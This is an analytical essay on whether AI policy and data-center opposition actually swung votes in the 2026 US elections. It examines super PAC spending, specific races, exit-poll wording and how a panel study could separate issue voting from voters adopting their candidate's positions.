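Leading the Future gave money to many candidates in safe seats, including some with little record on AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and 8 who each have a 50% chance. It can expect 38 + 4 = 42 wins out of 48, one more win than Leading the Future had, even if its money and its cause change no votes.

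The spending records fit this explanation. An analysis by The Intercept, summarized in HR NEWS (2026), found that the two groups' networks put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. By late October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, including about $2.3 million on competitive races. It lost most of those races, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which cites WIRED.

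A national swing toward Democrats also affected both groups' results. Leading the Future's losing candidates included the Republicans Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* had described Flint's district as reliably Republican. Public First also backed several Republicans who lost, and did better with Democrats, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. If Republicans lost whichever group supported them, party explains their defeats better than AI policy does.

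A candidate can also win without sharing the policy views of the group that backed them. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and came out in favor of the kind of state AI rules the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's top beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails for AI.

### Comparing a result with what the district would predict

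A better measure starts with how a candidate of the same party should have done:

Difference = actual margin − (district's previous margin + national swing)

Here are two hypothetical Democrats who campaigned for mandatory safety testing in a year when the country moved 8 points toward their party. Positive numbers are Democratic leads.

| | Previous margin | Expected margin | Actual margin | Difference |
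|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | −4 | +4 | +6 | +2 |
| Candidate B | −24 | −16 | −12 | +4 |

Candidate A won and Candidate B lost, but B did better relative to expectations. A list of wins and losses would show only A as a success for AI safety.

An analyst still can't tell from the differences what caused them, because campaign groups look for strong candidates, who would probably have beaten expectations without help. The analyst therefore needs to compare these candidates with others of the same party, in similar districts, who took no position on AI.

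The swing varies from place to place, so the expected margin is uncertain. WHYY's *Democrats won back support from 5 key groups that shifted toward Trump* (2026) reports that about 7 in 10 voters under 30 backed Democrats for the House, after splitting roughly evenly in the 2024 presidential race. Hispanic voters also shifted toward Democrats. If the expected margin didn't account for voters' ages, almost any position would therefore seem to help a Democrat in a university town.

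Small numbers are a further problem. Suppose that results miss their predictions by a standard deviation of 6 points. The average for 17 candidates then has a margin of error of

1.96 × 6 / √17

or about 3 points. The margin on the difference between 17 candidates and 48 is slightly larger. If a position on AI is worth 2 points, which would be a lot for one issue, this comparison would probably miss it. An analyst would do better to record the AI positions of all the candidates for the House, whether or not either group backed them.

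### Alex Bores's primary

Candidates in a primary all belong to the same party, so party affiliation can't explain why one beats another. In June 2026, Bores ran for the Democratic nomination in a Manhattan district after writing the RAISE Act, one of the first AI safety laws to pass a state legislature. With 85% of the vote counted, he trailed another state lawmaker, Micah Lasher, 35% to 39.1%.

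Bores lost even though the side that wanted AI regulation far outspent its opponents. Leading the Future's network spent about $8 million against him, while Public First spent $15 million supporting him by NDTV Profit's count, or $13.2 million by the count in HR NEWS. The money spent against him therefore probably doesn't explain his loss.

Lasher also had the support of Governor Kathy Hochul, former Mayor Michael Bloomberg and Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman. A super PAC backed by Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him. Democrats who trusted Nadler's judgment had a good reason to vote for Lasher that didn't involve AI. They could have admired the RAISE Act and still voted for Lasher, particularly if they expected him to vote much as Bores would on AI.

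It's unclear whether the attacks hurt Bores. The Intercept reported that many observers thought the attacks had helped him by letting him run as an enemy of the AI industry. If the observers were right, the issue gained him votes and he lost for other reasons. Nobody can tell from the final count, because there was no similar district where Bores ran without the attacks.

Leading the Future's first advertisement against Bores told voters that AI was at stake by focusing on his wish to regulate it at the state level, according to Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*. But the group's first advertisement for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, called him a "Trump conservative" and didn't mention AI directly, referring only to "promoting American technology investment" in the race against China.

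Gober won his primary. If the advertisement helped, the voters it persuaded were mostly responding to his loyalty to Trump, and few could have known that they were helping a campaign against state AI laws. Two early advertisements can't represent everything the groups ran over the next year. To measure how much of the campaign was about AI, a researcher would have to code all the advertisements and weight each one by how many people saw it. Without that, total spending is a poor measure of how much voters heard about AI.

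### Sherrod Brown in Ohio

Of the three races, Brown's is the best evidence that voters were responding to something related to AI. He attacked Senator Jon Husted over data centers throughout the campaign. KJZZ's *Democrat Sherrod Brown wins Ohio Senate race* (2026) reports that a leaked memo attributed to the Republicans' Senate campaign committee called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck," though NPR had not confirmed that the memo was genuine.

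Voters had other reasons to reject Husted. NDTV's *Sherrod Brown Flips Senate Seat In Ohio For Democrats, Ousts Republican* reports that Brown also attacked Husted's ties to a bribery scandal and his donations from Les Wexner, a former employer of Jeffrey Epstein. Fuel prices had soared during the war with Iran. About half of Ohio's voters viewed Brown favorably, compared with about 4 in 10 for Husted, who had been appointed to the seat and had never run for the Senate.

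Brown's 2024 Senate race in Ohio is an unusually good baseline for his 2026 result. He lost in 2024 by about four points, according to CBS News' *Sherrod Brown wins Ohio 2026 Senate election, flipping seat for Democrats* (2026). Husted got 45.1% in 2026, so Brown won by at most about 10 points and improved his margin by at most about 14. Only the improvement beyond the national swing could be due to data centers. Husted may also have been a weaker opponent than Bernie Moreno was in 2024.

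Even a large remainder would say little about AI safety rules, since Brown campaigned on data centers and energy costs.

### Darline Graham in South Carolina

Graham's loss to Annie Andrews, by about four points, was a bigger surprise. Trump had won South Carolina by 18 points in 2024, and committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.1 million to $4.8 million on her, by different counts. Carson told Politico that the result shows "being pro-data center can't help you" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

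The result doesn't show that, because Graham could have gained votes from her position on data centers and lost more for other reasons. She had been appointed after the death of her brother, Senator Lindsey Graham, and some campaign signs read "Say no to Dynasty Darline." She won the nomination with Trump's help, which angered supporters of Ralph Norman, the congressman she beat. *SC elects first Democrat to US Senate in 28 years* (Wilson and Adcox, 2026) reports that Norman refused to campaign with her and that his son endorsed Andrews.

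Norman's supporters also tried to organize a write-in vote, but this can't have decided the outcome by itself. Andrews had 50.6% of the vote when the Associated Press called the race, so she would have won even if everyone else had voted for Graham.

In an interview for WFAE's *Annie Andrews' surprise Senate win shakes up SC politics* (2026), the reporter Maayan Schechter said Andrews won because of her organization, her money, a good year for Democrats, and her focus on the economy, rural hospitals, Medicaid, inflation and housing. This is one reporter's judgment, but Schechter covered the campaign. Miller and colleagues say Andrews' technology agenda included phone-free schools and more protection for children online, neither of which is a rule about data centers.

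Comparing the two states suggests that Democrats didn't need the data center issue to make a very large gain. South Carolina's Senate margin was about 22 points more Democratic than its 2024 presidential margin. Ohio's was at most 21 points more Democratic, since Trump had won there by about 11. Data centers were central to the campaign in Ohio and much less so in South Carolina, yet the shifts were similar. The comparison is rough, because Graham had problems that Husted didn't, and Ohio might have shifted less without the data center issue.

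The Texas governor's race is also hard to interpret. Greg Abbott had wanted the state to be the center of AI development, then announced a halt to new data center permits before the election, but still lost. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that his opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the halt a pause "in name only." Voters may not have believed him, or they may have voted on other issues.

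### What the exit poll asked

Exit polls seem to avoid these problems because interviewers can ask voters directly what mattered. In NBC's exit poll, 23% of respondents called AI and data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" factor. The combined 56% voted Democratic by 65% to 33%.

The first difficulty is that the question combined AI with data centers, and news reports simplified it in different ways. Nazzaro and Frazin give the 23% and 33% as figures for data centers alone. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) says "AI data centers" were a major factor for over half of voters. The two reports may not be independent, because the firm SSRS polled voters for several news outlets at once, according to NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026).

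Respondents could also name as many major factors as they liked. Roughly nine in ten voters named government corruption, and about as many named the cost of living, according to CBS News (2026). The figure for the war with Iran was 74%, according to a social media post in Hot Air's *What the Exit Polls Say About Why Republicans Lost* (2026). Adding these to the 56% gives about 310%, so the average voter named about three of the four, and they can't all have decided the vote.

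The 65% to 33% split may not mean that AI won votes for Democrats, because the war produced nearly the same pattern, with 62% of those who called it crucial or major voting Democratic. A voter who was already angry with Trump's party could agree that its war, its prices and its data centers were all major factors. In that case, the percentage who voted Democratic mostly reflects existing anger at the party.

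AI ranks much lower when people have to choose:

| Poll, 2026 | What counts as choosing AI | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll, November | Calling "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor | 56 |
| Pew, October | Calling AI "very important" to one's vote | 44 |
| Puck, June | Picking AI first or second from 16 issues | 4 |
| Gallup, September | Naming computers or technology, unprompted, as the country's most important problem | 1 |

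Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) asked about AI as a separate issue and let people rate every issue. AI ranked 11th of 16, with 54% of Democratic candidates' supporters and 34% of Republican candidates' supporters calling it very important. Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) let people choose only two issues, and 1% put AI first. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* lets people answer in their own words, and 1% gave answers in the category "advancement of computers/technology."

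The low figures have faults too. The Puck poll came before the heaviest campaigning over data centers. Gallup asks about the country rather than the respondent's vote, and someone worried that AI will take jobs may well answer "jobs." An issue that very few voters rank first can also decide a close race. But the range from 56% to 1% comes largely from how much each question makes people choose among issues, and the questions with lower figures are more like voting, since each voter gets only one vote for Congress.

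Another weakness of exit polls is that people explain their vote after they have decided it. Someone who voted for Brown out of party loyalty, but had heard him talk about data centers for months, can give data centers as an acceptable reason when an interviewer asks. Graham and Coppock found a similar problem with questions about changed attitudes.

Republicans' behavior suggests that data centers changed fewer votes than the 56% figure implies. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a data center in their own area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Pew found that 44% of Republican candidates' supporters disliked leaders who back local data centers, while only 14% liked them. The 44% supported the party's candidates despite disagreeing with many of its politicians about data centers.

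The best statistical evidence on the other side comes from an August survey of 1,000 adults, described in The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Among people who opposed local data centers, 48% planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to plan to vote Democratic after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics.

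That helps rule out the simplest alternative, that Democrats simply dislike data centers more. But two self-described moderate Republicans can feel very differently about Trump, and the one who has soured on him may reject both his candidates and his data centers. Each person also took the survey only once, so it can't show whether their opinion of data centers or their choice of candidate came first.

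### Choosing a candidate first and a position afterward

Voters can choose a candidate for other reasons and then adopt that candidate's position. By Election Day, the result looks the same as if they had chosen the candidate because of the position. The two can be told apart only by people who start with a conflict between their views and their candidate:

| View in spring | If opinions of AI change votes | If votes change opinions of AI |
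|---|---|---|
| Backs the Republican, wants strict AI rules | Some switch to the Democrat | Some stop wanting strict rules |
| Backs the Democrat, opposes strict AI rules | Some switch to the Republican | Some start wanting strict rules |

Either way, people who want strict rules end up voting more Democratic than before. An exit poll records only this result, but a *panel*, which interviews the same people several times, can show whether they changed their vote or their view on strict rules.

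Gabriel Lenz used panel surveys to separate the two in *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming* (2009). One of his four cases was the 2000 presidential campaign, when George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest some of their Social Security taxes in the stock market and Al Gore opposed the plan. As the candidates argued about it, people's opinions of the plan lined up more closely with their choice of candidate. Researchers had usually taken such a change to mean that a campaign had made voters give an issue more weight.

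Lenz found little sign of that. People who learned during the campaign where Bush and Gore stood tended to adopt the position of the candidate they already preferred. Their earlier opinions of the plan barely predicted whether they changed candidates. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), he extended the work to more issues and countries and reached a similar conclusion about policy, though voters did respond to how well politicians performed, for example on the economy.

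In 2026, this would mean that voters punished Republicans for prices and the war, and that some of them adopted the Democrats' view of AI in the process. *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes* (David Broockman and Daniel Butler, 2017) provides experimental evidence that voters adopt politicians' views. State legislators sent letters explaining their positions to some of their constituents, who often moved toward the legislator's view even when the letter gave little justification.

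Other researchers think that whether voters follow the opinions of a party or candidate depends on the issue and the voter. Thomas Carsey and Geoffrey Layman studied an American panel from the 1990s in *Changing Sides or Changing Minds?* (2006). Among people who knew that the parties differed on an issue, those who cared about it were more likely to change their party to fit their opinion, while those who didn't care much changed their opinion to fit their party. Party loyalty is harder to change than one vote, so this is strong evidence that some people put the issue first.

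Michael Tesler argues in *Priming Predispositions and Changing Policy Positions* (2015) that campaigns mostly change weakly held opinions. When people have firm attitudes, such as those about religion or race, a campaign is more likely to make them vote on those attitudes than to change them. Most opinions about policy are weakly held, so Tesler and Lenz agree on many cases, but Tesler's account allows exceptions.

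A single survey answer is a noisy measure of what somebody thinks, and noise makes early opinions look like poor predictors of later votes. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder showed in *The Strength of Issues* (2008) that averaging many questions on related policies makes people's opinions look much more stable and more closely tied to their votes. A panel with a single question on AI would therefore tend to understate how many people base their vote on the issue.

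Tesler's distinction probably matters most for AI. Few people have firm opinions about audits or licenses for advanced models, so they could easily take their candidate's position. They are more likely to have firm opinions about a data center next to their home. In the August survey, 52% of Republicans opposed one in their community despite Trump's strong support for building them. Some could still have been following a local Republican who disagreed with him, and some of the 76% of Democrats who were opposed could have been following their own party.

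No panel on AI seems to have followed voters through the 2026 campaign in the way this question requires. It would have needed to:

- start before the candidates in a race took clear positions on AI
- ask several masked questions about specific rules, in the same words each time, and separate ones about data centers
- ask at every interview which candidate people preferred and where they thought each candidate stood
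- include races in which nobody campaigned on AI, to show how much opinions and votes would have changed anyway
- interview people again after the election, and check public records to see whether they voted

The panel would also have to be large, because most people's answers would not show whether their view on AI rules or their choice of candidate came first. Suppose that 15% of 5,000 people start out disagreeing with their candidate about AI rules, and that half of those learn of the disagreement during the campaign. That leaves 375 people, and the share of them who change candidates would have a margin of error of about 5 points. With a panel of 1,000, only 75 people would be left, and the margin would be 11 points.

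Even then, the people who learn where a candidate stands on AI aren't a random sample. They probably follow politics more closely and may already be more loyal to their party. Researchers could reduce this problem by sending a randomly chosen part of the panel an accurate summary of both candidates' positions.

Leading the Future has said it will keep spending in the 2028 campaign, and Carson expects the issue of AI to test candidates from both parties then. A panel study of that election would have to conduct its first interviews before most of those candidates have stated their positions on AI.
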